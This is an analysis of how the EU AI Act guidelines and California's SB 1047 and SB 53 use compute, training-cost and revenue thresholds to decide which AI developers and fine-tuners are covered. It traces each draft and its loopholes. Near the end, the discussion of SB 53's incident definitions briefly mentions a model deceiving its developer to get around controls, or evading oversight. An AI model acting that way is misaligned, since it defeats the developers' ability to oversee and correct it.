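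They would still count data that is useful only to the model in training. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Searching for a good move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on the result took about 10^11, so a count limited to the training step would miss more than 99 percent of the operations. The same issue applies to reasoning models, whose developers also have them generate many attempts at a problem and learn from the results.

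The Commission is stricter than the study about models assembled from older ones. If a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from four existing models, each trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the Commission counts at least 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the four, because combining models tends to reuse their existing abilities. They admitted that a developer could exploit this to hide compute.

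Neither approach counts inference compute, an omission that Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, considers a loophole.

### Estimates and the margin of error

Developers may estimate compute from their hardware or from the model's design. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision. The Commission offers the standard formula only for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and not for mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3.

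In April the AI Office would have accepted approximations that changed the result by less than 5 percent. The Commission now accepts an estimate if, in the developer's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30 percent. A developer that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP can therefore report in good faith that it is below the 10^25 threshold, even though the true figure could be 30 percent higher, at 1.04 × 10^25.

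The new margin is generous, but 5 percent was probably unworkable. When Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, which exceeds the new margin. The differences came mostly from problems that outsiders face, and a developer with its own logs should do better. They recommended that developers report both estimates and that the regulator take the geometric mean, which would have made it harder for developers to pick the more convenient method. The Commission lets developers choose the method but requires them to document their assumptions.

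### When a developer must notify

The Act's two-week deadline depends on when a developer knows that its model will cross the threshold. The Commission expects developers to know this early, so they must estimate the model's cumulative compute before starting the main pre-training run. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, they must send it, to two significant digits, and explain how they arrived at it. If it doesn't, they must keep monitoring the total for as long as the model exists.

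The April draft asked only for an advance estimate of pre-training compute. The difference matters more as developers shift effort to later training. Erben and colleagues estimate that about 20 percent of DeepSeek-R1's compute went into post-training. A developer that plans 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and a similar split will use about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total. The July guidelines require it to notify the Commission before training starts, whereas the draft would have let it wait until later training made it clear that the model would reach the threshold.

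A provider also cannot restart the count by releasing an update. The Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the main pre-training run as part of the same model, so the compute total keeps growing. The AI Office had proposed to treat a provider's own modifications as a new model if they used more than about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, but the Commission dropped that proposal.

The Commission confirms that a provider may rebut the presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model falls short of the most advanced models. A provider that has not finished training can submit forecasts of benchmark results. Providers cannot argue that their safety measures remove the risk, because in the Commission's view a model with strong safeguards still poses systemic risks that need managing. The duties for systemic-risk models apply while the Commission considers the rebuttal.

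### Companies that modify another developer's model

The Commission treats a company that modifies another developer's model as a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original. Thousands of companies fine-tune models they did not build, and treating them all as providers would extend the Act to far more firms than its drafters had in mind. But if none were providers, a company could retrain a model almost completely and leave the original developer responsible for the result.

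A company that uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to fine-tune a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP does not become a provider, because the threshold is one third of the original training compute, or 10^25 FLOP. It would have to double its fine-tuning compute to reach that threshold, at a cost of around $7 million at the price Heim and Koessler assumed.

A second company also uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP, but to modify a model whose developer has kept its training compute secret. If the company cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes one third of the relevant threshold. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and one third of that is about 3.3 × 10^24. The second company has exceeded this amount, so it becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk and has to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, and secure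 it against theft.

| Original model | Modifier's line in the April draft | Modifier's line in the July guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk, known to have used 3 × 10^25 FLOP | about 3 × 10^24 | 10^25 |
| Systemic risk, compute unknown | about 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| No systemic risk, known to have used 10^24 FLOP | about 3 × 10^21 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| No systemic risk, compute unknown | about 3 × 10^21 | 3.3 × 10^22 |

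The fallback is harsh, whether or not the Commission intended it to be. Apart from a few special cases, such as models the Commission has designated below 10^25, it equals the lowest threshold that any model in the class could have. Companies that modify models from secretive developers therefore have less room before they reach the threshold than companies that modify open models, whose compute they can estimate themselves.

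The Commission prefers a relative threshold because training on a given amount of text takes more compute with a larger model. Under a fixed threshold, as in the April draft, a company could change a small model extensively without crossing it, but would cross it with modest changes to a large one. Under a relative threshold, a company that fully retrains any model crosses at about a third of the model's original number of training tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B that is 5.2 trillion tokens, which very few companies would attempt. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far fewer, and the Commission expects few modifiers to cross the threshold at present. Those who do need only document their own changes and data, provided the model poses no systemic risk.

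Compute is a weaker guide to risk for modifications than for pre-training, since even light fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. The Commission's reasoning implies that the original provider should anticipate such changes in its own risk assessment, and that it could foresee all but very large modifications. This is reasonable when the provider controls access to the model, but more doubtful when anyone can download it, because the provider may foresee misuse without being able to stop it.

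The July rule for modifiers also dropped a second test that the AI Office had proposed in April for models below 10^25 FLOP. Under that test, a modifier that knew the original model's training compute and pushed the combined total above 10^25 would have become the provider of a model with systemic risk. The Office pointed out that otherwise nobody would have assessed those risks. A company can now take a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, add 2.5 × 10^24 and end up with 1.15 × 10^25, while staying under the one-third threshold of 3 × 10^24. The same is possible with any original model above 7.5 × 10^24. The Commission could still step in, because the one-third threshold is only indicative and it can designate models individually, but the company would have no automatic duty to notify it.

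The Commission also does not specify whether companies should add up the compute from repeated modifications, as the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes. A company that fine-tunes the 3 × 10^25 model three times, using 4 × 10^24 each time, passes 10^25 in total but never in a single round. Since the Act counts a model's own training cumulatively, a cautious company would add the rounds together.

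### Objections to the draft, and the experts' advice

The consultation ran from 22 April to 22 May 2025. The Business Software Alliance, which represents enterprise software companies, warned that a rigid compute threshold would create legal uncertainty and could misidentify which companies the law covers (BSA, 2025). It asked for a more flexible test based on risk. The criticism has some force, but a flexible test would hardly have reduced the uncertainty, because companies can calculate their training compute but would have to guess how the regulator will judge risk.

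Other industry groups accepted compute with reservations. AFME, a trade body for financial markets, thought 10^22 FLOP sufficient for the time being but did not want compute to be the only criterion. Its members fine-tune models for their own use, and it asked the Commission to treat this as ordinary business and never to class a bank as a provider for doing it. The one-third rule gives them most of what AFME asked for, without an outright exemption. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, preferred compute to the amount of training data, because data quality matters more than quantity and developers have to track compute anyway. It asked for a capability test as an alternative but conceded that current benchmarks were too unstable to rely on fully.

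The Commission gave the same reason for keeping compute, which it calls an "imperfect proxy", and left open a later move to benchmarks. It had also commissioned work on alternatives. Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Joint Research Centre ran a pool of 15 outside experts, who produced six studies. According to the Joint Research Centre (2025), the studies informed the guidelines, though it did not publish the collection until October. One study proposes a way to classify modified models by how much their behaviour has changed, which would address the main weakness of the one-third rule.

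Erben and colleagues, the Commission's experts, recommended raising the upper threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP because the current figure would capture too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They thought a compute threshold worked best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to about 2,000, too wide a range to predict the regulator's workload. The Commission has kept the threshold at 10^25. It could not have raised it through guidelines, because changing the figure in the Act requires a separate legal instrument.

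### Since August 2026

During the first year that the duties applied, the Commission had no power to enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission had announced in its *General FAQ* that it would fully enforce all the duties from that date. Providers that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This later deadline applies to Llama 3.1 405B, which dates from July 2024.

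The EU also reopened the Act in 2026 with an "omnibus", a package of amendments meant to lighten its digital rules. Negotiators reached a political agreement on 7 May. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) lists no change to the compute thresholds in its summary of the deal, which it based on the institutions' press releases before the text was public. The main relief was a delay to the rules for high-risk AI systems, from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems covered by product-safety law. Providers of general-purpose models got no comparable delay, and the AI Office gained a larger role in overseeing products built on their models. Ansari's survey, dated 10 September 2026, still lists the 10^25 FLOP presumption as in force.

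## Adding a cost floor: the drafts of California's SB 1047

In June 2024, Senator Scott Wiener added a cost test to SB 1047, his bill on frontier models. The main argument for such a test is that a company that can spend $100 million on a single training run can also afford to find out whether the resulting model is dangerous. The Future Society estimates that, for an investment of $100 million, the EU's heaviest duties would cost between $70,000 and $1.34 million, a very small expense for a large laboratory.

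Cost is also easier to grasp than compute. Founders and professors know whether they are about to spend $100 million on a model, but few could say offhand how many operations it will take. A university group with a $2 million grant can see that it is exempt. A cost test also doesn't depend on revenue, so it still covers a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sold nothing.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a June 18 hearing, relied on the same argument. It called the bill's requirements "not onerous", partly because they applied only to models that took more than $100 million in computing power to train.

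Developers would have calculated this cost themselves from the average market price of cloud computing, leaving out salaries and data. A company that trains on its own chips, as Google does, would have had to use the price an outside customer pays, even if its own costs were lower.

The $100 million figure appeared in commentary on SB 1047 before it became a legal test. Akin Gump's *California Introduces Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a law firm's note from the week Wiener introduced the bill, mentions that a model at the bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cost over $100 million to train. When Wiener added the same figure to the definition four months later, it could be read as a plainer statement of the compute test, and at 2024 prices the two were nearly equivalent.

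### The definition, version by version

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of the bill, from Wiener's first draft to the text that went to the governor in September. The bill imposed duties on developers of "covered models", and the legislature changed the definition of that term at least five times.

| Version | New models covered | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| February 7 | More than 10^26 FLOP "in 2024", or similar expected performance on benchmarks, or similar general capability | Original developer responsible, however extensive the fine-tuning |
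| March 20 | More than 10^26 FLOP "in 2024", or enough compute to match or beat such a model | No change |
| April 8 | More than 10^26 FLOP in any year, or enough compute to match or beat a 10^26 model of 2024 | No change |
| June 5 | More than 10^26 FLOP **and** more than $100 million | Original developer no longer responsible above 25 percent of the original compute |
| June 20 | No change | Fine-tuner responsible from 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
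| August 19 | No change | Fine-tuner responsible from 3 × 10^25 FLOP **and** more than $10 million |

### The similar-performance clause

Wiener took the threshold of 10^26 FLOP from Biden's executive order. In a statement quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), he explained that the largest models of the time had probably used only about 10^25 FLOP. He said tests had found no hazardous capabilities in those models, but had found warning signs that much larger models might have some. He therefore wanted developers to start testing above 10^26 FLOP.

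A fixed compute threshold can miss capable models as training methods improve. If a developer learns to get the same performance from a quarter of the compute, a model trained with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP can do what once took 10^26, yet it falls below a threshold of 10^26. The first draft, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), therefore also covered any model with similar expected performance on common benchmarks. It included models that fell short on one benchmark but had "similar general capability", presumably so that one bad result would not exempt them.

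In March Wiener dropped the part of the second route about general capability and tied the rest more closely to compute. The route now covered a model if its developer had used enough compute to expect performance similar to, or better than, that of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024. Because the standard of performance was fixed at 2024, the compute needed to reach it would fall as methods improved, and so would the effective threshold. The clause was written to cover efficient developers, who could reach that standard with less compute.

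The words "in 2024" also appeared in the plain compute test, where they made little sense because, read literally, they limited the test to models trained that year. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, they were left over from an earlier round of drafting. In the April 8 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), they remain only in the performance clause.

A coalition of industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that there was "little to no certainty" about what the definition meant in practice. The Senate Judiciary Committee, whose analysis was otherwise sympathetic to the bill, agreed that the definition was unclear and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. Wiener promised to work on the definition.

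The complaint seems justified, for a reason that neither the coalition nor the committee gave. The clause required developers to compare their models with a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024, but no developer is known to have released one that year. Before training, a start-up would have had to predict its model's scores and compare them with those of a model that may not have existed and that nobody outside the leading laboratories had seen.

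The early drafts let a developer exempt a model before training it by certifying that it would have no hazardous capability, for instance because it would be weaker than an existing model that plainly had none. Wiener first called this a "positive safety determination" and later a "limited duty exemption". It resembled the EU's rebuttal, except that the developer made the decision itself. The developer had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury, so the exemption offered little reassurance to a small company unsure whether the law applied to it. By April the bill also protected developers who made a mistake in good faith, provided that they reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until they complied.

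The Senate passed the bill on May 21 with the performance clause still in place.

### From "or" to "and"

On June 5 Wiener replaced the two alternative tests with two that both had to be met. A model now had to exceed 10^26 FLOP, and that amount of computation had to cost more than $100 million. The California Legislature's text of that day strikes out the performance clause.

Developers who could match a 2024 frontier model with less compute gained the most, because any model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP was now exempt, however capable it was. Start-ups and academics gained certainty, though most had probably never been covered. The amendment also exempted anyone who could buy more than 10^26 FLOP for less than $100 million, and it removed no existing exemptions.

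MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, an analysis by a legislative tracking firm, attributes the change to critics' fears that many models would soon pass 10^26 and that the performance clause would come to cover small models. Wiener said that the bill placed "sensible guardrails" on well-resourced developers while leaving start-ups free of new burdens. "I want this to be light touch," he said, according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. He was also under pressure from start-up founders, who were stepping up their campaign to limit or kill the bill that same week, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024).

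Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who supported the bill, welcomed most of the June changes as clarifications but thought that this one severely weakened the bill. Under the old definition, a model was covered if it met either test, and the performance test would have covered more models each year as methods improved. Now a model had to meet both tests, and the cost test would get harder to meet each year as computing became cheaper. He therefore expected the bill to grow looser over time, starting within months.

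### The effect of cheaper computing

The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 percent of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100. The number of chip-hours needed for 10^26 FLOP is then:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million

These chip-hours cost $139 million at $2 an hour, so the model is covered. At $1.40 they cost $97 million, and the same model is exempt even though it is just as capable and dangerous. Below $1.44 an hour, the compute test no longer affects which models are covered, and the effective threshold is the amount of compute that $100 million buys.

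| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | Training compute above which a model is covered |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $139 million | 10^26 |
| $1.40 | $97 million | 1.03 × 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.44 × 10^26 |
| $0.70 | $49 million | 2.06 × 10^26 |

A faster chip at the same hourly price has the same effect, as does better use of the same chip. If the developer gets 6 × 10^14 operations per second out of each H100, the run takes 46 million chip-hours and costs $93 million even at $2 an hour.

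In mid-2024, nobody could say for certain whether 10^26 FLOP cost more than $100 million. Heim and Koessler estimated about $70 million. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, also arrived at $70 million in a rough calculation cited by Mowshowitz, but at $110 million if the developer rented A100s, an older chip. The bill referred to average market prices without specifying a chip or how efficiently a developer should assume it runs. A developer near the threshold could therefore have chosen reasonable assumptions that put its cost on whichever side of $100 million suited it.

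The legislature did settle which date's prices to use. The June 5 text used prices "at the time of training", which is ambiguous for a run that lasts several months. From June 20 the bill used prices at the start of training, so a developer would know whether it was covered before its duties began, and a fall in prices during the run would not exempt it.

The bill also indexed the $100 million to inflation from January 2026, using California's consumer price index. Indexing is common in laws with dollar thresholds, because inflation would otherwise lower them in real terms. Here, the amount of compute needed to reach the threshold was already rising, and indexing raised it further. With inflation at 3 percent, $100 million becomes $103 million after a year, and a training run that costs $102 million goes from covered to exempt. At $1.40 per chip-hour, the compute needed to reach the threshold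 rises from 1.03 × 10^26 to 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP.

Indexing the threshold to inflation matters much less than the price of chips. At the 2.1-year doubling time Heim and Koessler cite, a dollar buys about 39 percent more computation each year, and adjusting for 3 percent inflation adds little to that. The bill required the state to round the adjusted figure to the nearest $100, which is oddly precise for a test whose result could differ by tens of millions of dollars depending on the assumed chip.

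In his later *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz was "very confident" that 10^26 FLOP would cost less than $100 million by January 2027. At the same doubling rate, a run that cost $139 million in mid-2024 would cost about $60 million by then, which supports his prediction. The cost test alone would then decide which new models were covered.

### How much the change weakened the bill

Wiener's supporters could reply that the old definition left developers unsure whether they were covered, and that a law is badly written if it frightens start-ups it was never meant to cover. This is a good reason to delete the performance clause, but it does not explain why the bill needed a cost test. Wiener could have kept only the 10^26 FLOP threshold, which would have been clearer than either version because developers would not have needed benchmarks or chip prices to tell whether they were covered.

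The reason for the cost test must be the fear that many developers would soon pass 10^26 operations. At the doubling rate above, a training run that cost $139 million in 2024 would cost about $10 million eight years later, within reach of a well-funded start-up or a consortium of universities. The cost test would have kept small developers exempt without the legislature having to raise the compute threshold.

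The test would not have exempted the leading laboratories either. Their training compute was growing about fourfold a year, while falling prices would have raised the threshold by only 39 percent. The test would have exempted the developers behind them, who could reproduce the previous year's abilities for less than $100 million. Mowshowitz acknowledged this. He expected the biggest models to cost far more than the floor, so a model below it would usually be weaker than one that somebody had already tested. He added that its developer could have claimed the limited duty exemption anyway.

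The disagreement is partly about what makes a model dangerous. A cost test covers the right developers if the danger comes from being the first to reach a new level of ability. But if the danger comes from the ability itself, the tenth model that can help someone build a weapon is as dangerous as the first, and may be more so if its developer is careless. The old clause was written for this second case, which the cost test doesn't cover. The Assembly committee recognised the gap and wrote that the legislature might have to change the cost test if 10^26 FLOP came to cost less than $100 million and such models proved broadly capable of critical harm. An agency could adjust the compute figure from 2027, but not the dollar amount.

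The Assembly committee abolished the limited duty exemption before the end of the month. It quoted the Chamber of Commerce, which had called the exemption a catch-22 because developers had to judge a model's capabilities before training it but could not know them until afterward. The committee also reasoned that a bill which treats models above a certain size as risky should not fully exempt some of them. The change made the new definition a fixed trigger. Developers of large but harmless models could no longer claim an exemption, so the exact position of the threshold mattered more than it had when Mowshowitz wrote his first reaction.

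By July, the law firm Orrick (2024) was summarising the bill's targets as the developers of "the most powerful and well-funded" models.

### Who answers for a fine-tuned model

Open-source developers had a different worry, that they would be held responsible for uses of their models they could not control. Under the early drafts, a company that published a model remained responsible for every version other people built from it, even if an outsider retrained it almost completely. The only exception was for an "entirely independently trained" model.

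The June 5 text released the original developer from responsibility once someone else had fine-tuned the model with more than 25 percent of the original training compute. Mowshowitz, who had suggested a similar rule, thought this was the best of the changes. MultiState quotes him as reasoning that if the fine-tuning used less than that, the original developer "did most of the work" and so still bears the consequences.

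Two weeks later the Assembly committee replaced the threshold of 25% of the original model's training compute with a fixed 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Anyone who used at least that much to fine-tune a covered model would become the developer of a new covered model. The change raised the threshold slightly for an original trained with 10^26 FLOP, from 2.5 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^25. But it lowered the threshold from 10^26 to 3 × 10^25 for an original trained with 4 × 10^26, so responsibility would pass to the fine-tuner at a much lower level of compute. In 2025 the European Commission made the opposite change, replacing a fixed figure with one third of the original compute.

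The rule applied only to models that were already covered. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, was not covered, so the rule did not apply to an academic who fine-tuned it. Even for a covered model, the threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP was very high. At the chip speed and the $2 per chip-hour used above, reaching it takes about 21 million chip-hours and costs $42 million.

That protected fine-tuners, but it left the original developer responsible. The Assembly committee doubted whether any developer could guarantee that a model would stay safe after so much further training. It cited leaked figures that put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's advice that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. On those figures, fine-tuning can alter a model with one 65-millionth of the data used to train it. The committee passed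 the rule anyway and left the agency to revise the amount.

Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047*, by an opponent of the bill, argues that the cost test did little for open source, because a university in California would still find it hard to use a large open model if the developer withheld it for being unable to prevent dangerous modifications. This is a fair point about the June and July texts, because a small user can be exempt from the bill and still be harmed by its effect on the user's supplier.

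### The $10 million floor

Wiener announced another round of amendments on August 15. The bill would now cover fine-tuners only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning, again at market prices and adjusted for inflation. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the new floor would "further protect the open-source ecosystem". *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a document by the bill's supporters, also gives $10 million as the amount below which a fine-tuner has no obligations.

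At the prices of the time, the new $10 million floor exempted almost nobody. At $2 per chip-hour, $10 million bought about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the 3 × 10^25 FLOP a fine-tuner had to use to be covered. The floor would have made a difference only if the price fell to 48 cents per chip-hour. Mowshowitz presumed this would happen by January 2027, but at the doubling rate he needed for his other prediction, 3 × 10^25 FLOP would still cost about $18 million then.

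The cost floor protected fine-tuners against later changes to the compute threshold. From 2027, the agency could have lowered the fine-tuning threshold, for instance to 10^24 FLOP, which costs about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour. Anyone spending that little would still have been exempt because, as Inside Global Tech explained, the agency had no power over the dollar figures. For a graduate student, who would never have come near either threshold, the benefit was mostly reassurance. That still had some value, since many people in the debate believed the bill would regulate ordinary fine-tuning.

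A second August change, which probably mattered more in practice, made clear that a developer becomes responsible only if it does the full amount of fine-tuning itself. An open model may already have been fine-tuned several times before someone downloads it, and nobody may know how much compute that took. If one company adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the result, and another adds 1.5 × 10^25, neither reaches the threshold, although their total exceeds it. Calvin thought ordinary legal principles would stop companies from deliberately splitting a run this way.

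Wiener also limited the original developer's liability to harms that it had caused or "materially enabled". If a criminal could have built an equally dangerous model from scratch, the developer of the model he modified would not be liable. This did more to answer the Assembly committee's doubts than any of the fine-tuning thresholds, because it changed what the developer was responsible for, regardless of the amount of compute.

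JD Supra's *Proposed California AI Law SB 1047* quotes the final definition, which includes both compute tests and both dollar floors. The bill reached Governor Gavin Newsom on September 9, and he vetoed it on September 29. According to Foley & Lardner (2024), one of his concerns was which models it covered.

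## Adding a revenue test: the drafts of California's SB 53

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which uses a developer's annual revenue instead of the cost of its training run. Companies already calculate their revenue for investors and tax returns, and at large companies outside auditors usually check the total. Revenue doesn't depend on assumptions about chips, whereas the cost of a training run under SB 1047 did. An attorney general who doubts the figure can compare it with the company's accounts.

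A revenue test also doesn't weaken as computing gets cheaper, the way SB 1047's cost test would have. If anything, SB 53's test gets stricter over time, because the law does not adjust its $500 million threshold for inflation. With 3 percent annual inflation, $500 million would be worth about $370 million in 2025 dollars after ten years.

Revenue also gives some indication of a developer's ability to pay and its reach. A company that takes in $500 million a year can afford staff to write a safety plan, and SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of that revenue. Because revenue usually comes from customers, a developer above the threshold probably has a widely used model. At $20 a month, it would need about 2.1 million subscribers to earn $500 million in a year.

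On July 7, 2025, in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*, Anthropic proposed disclosure rules for only the largest developers. Legislators would identify these developers by some combination of compute, computing cost, test results, revenue and research spending. Anthropic gave two example thresholds from its internal discussions: about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. It invited start-ups to comment and wanted the figures reviewed regularly. It didn't make clear whether exceeding either figure should be enough or whether legislators should choose one.

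### From compute alone to two tiers

Wiener's amendments of July 8, a day later, contained no dollar threshold. They defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 FLOP. MultiState, in *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, noted that similar bills, such as New York's, had a dollar threshold as well as a compute threshold.

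The July 8 text justified using compute alone with a finding that 10^26 FLOP "captures only highly resourced developers" that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on their models. That finding was doubtful, because even a supporter's guide to the bill, *SB 53 FAQs*, followed Heim and Koessler in estimating that such a run would cost in the high tens of millions. A start-up could pay for that out of one large funding round. The enacted law omits the finding.

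Wiener agreed to add a revenue test when the bill came before the Assembly's privacy committee on July 16. To count as a large developer, a company now also needed more than $100 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the test was meant to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, and the figure came from Anthropic. The committee did not mention Anthropic's alternative of $1 billion in spending.

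The committee also presented the revenue test as a response to the California expert report, which had called compute an imperfect measure that works best as an initial filter. This reason is less convincing, because the same report cautioned against generic company-level thresholds. The revenue test addresses the burden on start-ups, but it doesn't fix the weakness of compute as a measure of risk, because a developer's sales don't show whether its model is dangerous.

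Judging by Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, legislators raised the revenue figure to $500 million around the end of August. The September 5 text combined that figure with two tiers also found in the enacted law, frontier developers and large frontier developers.

| Version | Who has the full duties | Who has lighter duties |
|---|---|---|
| July 8 | Developers above 10^26 FLOP | Nobody |
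| July 16 amendments | Developers above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in revenue | Nobody |
| September 5 | Developers above 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue, including affiliates | All other developers above 10^26 FLOP |

Suppose three developers have each trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and have revenues of $20 million, $300 million and $2 billion. Under the July 8 draft, all three had the full duties. The July 16 amendments exempted the $20 million developer. In September the bill covered that developer again, but with lighter duties, and reduced the $300 million developer's duties to the same level. The $2 billion developer had the full duties throughout.

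The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), prepared for a hearing on September 11, listed the higher figure among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". The same round of changes removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The committee explained more fully that the two tiers put the stricter duties on better-resourced developers while keeping basic reporting and whistleblower rules for everyone above the compute threshold.

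It did not explain why the figure should be $500 million, and it is hard to tell who wanted that number. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups made the opposite complaint, that a size test left out small developers of risky models, and a higher threshold leaves out more of them. All the registered opponents were business associations, so the request may have come from members they did not name. Wiener says in the hearing transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), that he worked on the amendments with stakeholders and the governor's administration. Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, told the committee that the amendments also added transparency requirements for small developers.

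The September text also narrowed which models the bill covers. Under the July versions, a large developer's duties covered its foundation models in general, although it could exclude those that posed no material catastrophic risk if it explained how it chose them. In the September text, most duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A large frontier developer that also sells a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP no longer has to account for that model in its safety plan.

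Governor Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047.

### What each tier owes

Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

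| Duty or penalty | Frontier developer at or below $500 million | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new or substantially modified frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and imminent dangers to life to an appropriate authority within 24 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
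| Allow safety staff to report dangers without retaliation, and inform them of this right | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework, and review it every year | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each release | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of assessed risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |
| Run an anonymous internal channel for safety staff | No | Yes |
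| Pay civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The basic facts are the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A developer can include these in the model card it publishes anyway, and a reader can't judge from them whether the model is dangerous.

A smaller frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't have to test its model for the dangers that might lead to them. Three of the four kinds of incident involve harm that has already happened, such as a death after someone steals the model. The fourth occurs when a model, outside a test designed to provoke deception, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer that isn't looking for such deception may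 never notice it.

The last row of the table matters most for enforcement. The section on civil penalties covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law without risking a fine under it. The state might find grounds to sue under other laws, because SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place. The whistleblower rules are stronger because an employee can sue a frontier developer of any size for retaliation, and the court can order the developer to stop and to pay the employee's legal fees. These rules also protect staff who report dangers from the developer's smaller models.

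Built In's *Will California’s New AI Law Lead to National Standards — or Chaos?* objects that the revenue threshold frees smaller companies from worrying about oversight. This is wrong about the text, which gives every developer above 10^26 FLOP duties, whatever its revenue. In practice, though, a small developer that neglects its paperwork may have little to worry about.

### Whose computing and whose revenue

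A person becomes a frontier developer at the start of a training run if they intend to use more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) and other material changes. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the first run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning exceeds the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

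The law is less clear about companies that modify another developer's model. Suppose a bank takes an open model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and adds 10^24 of its own. The definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", which suggests that only the bank's own 10^24 counts and that the bank has no duties. A critic interprets the definition this way in the newsletter post *More on SB 53*. A reader replied that the bill also requires developers to count "the original training run", and asked why that would not include the run behind the borrowed model. The first reading seems better, because the bank did not use the computing power for that run.

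Revenue is easier to attribute. The law combines the gross revenues of the developer and its affiliates, meaning anyone who controls the developer, anyone it controls, and anyone under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries. If a company with $2 billion in sales owns a laboratory that earns $50 million, the laboratory's total is $2.05 billion, which makes it a large frontier developer. The total excludes the revenue of an investor with a small stake and no control.

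The July amendment counted only the revenue of "the person" that trained the model, so a corporation could have put its AI work in a subsidiary with no sales and argued that the subsidiary was exempt. In September, legislators closed this loophole by also counting affiliates' revenue, in the same text that raised the revenue threshold.

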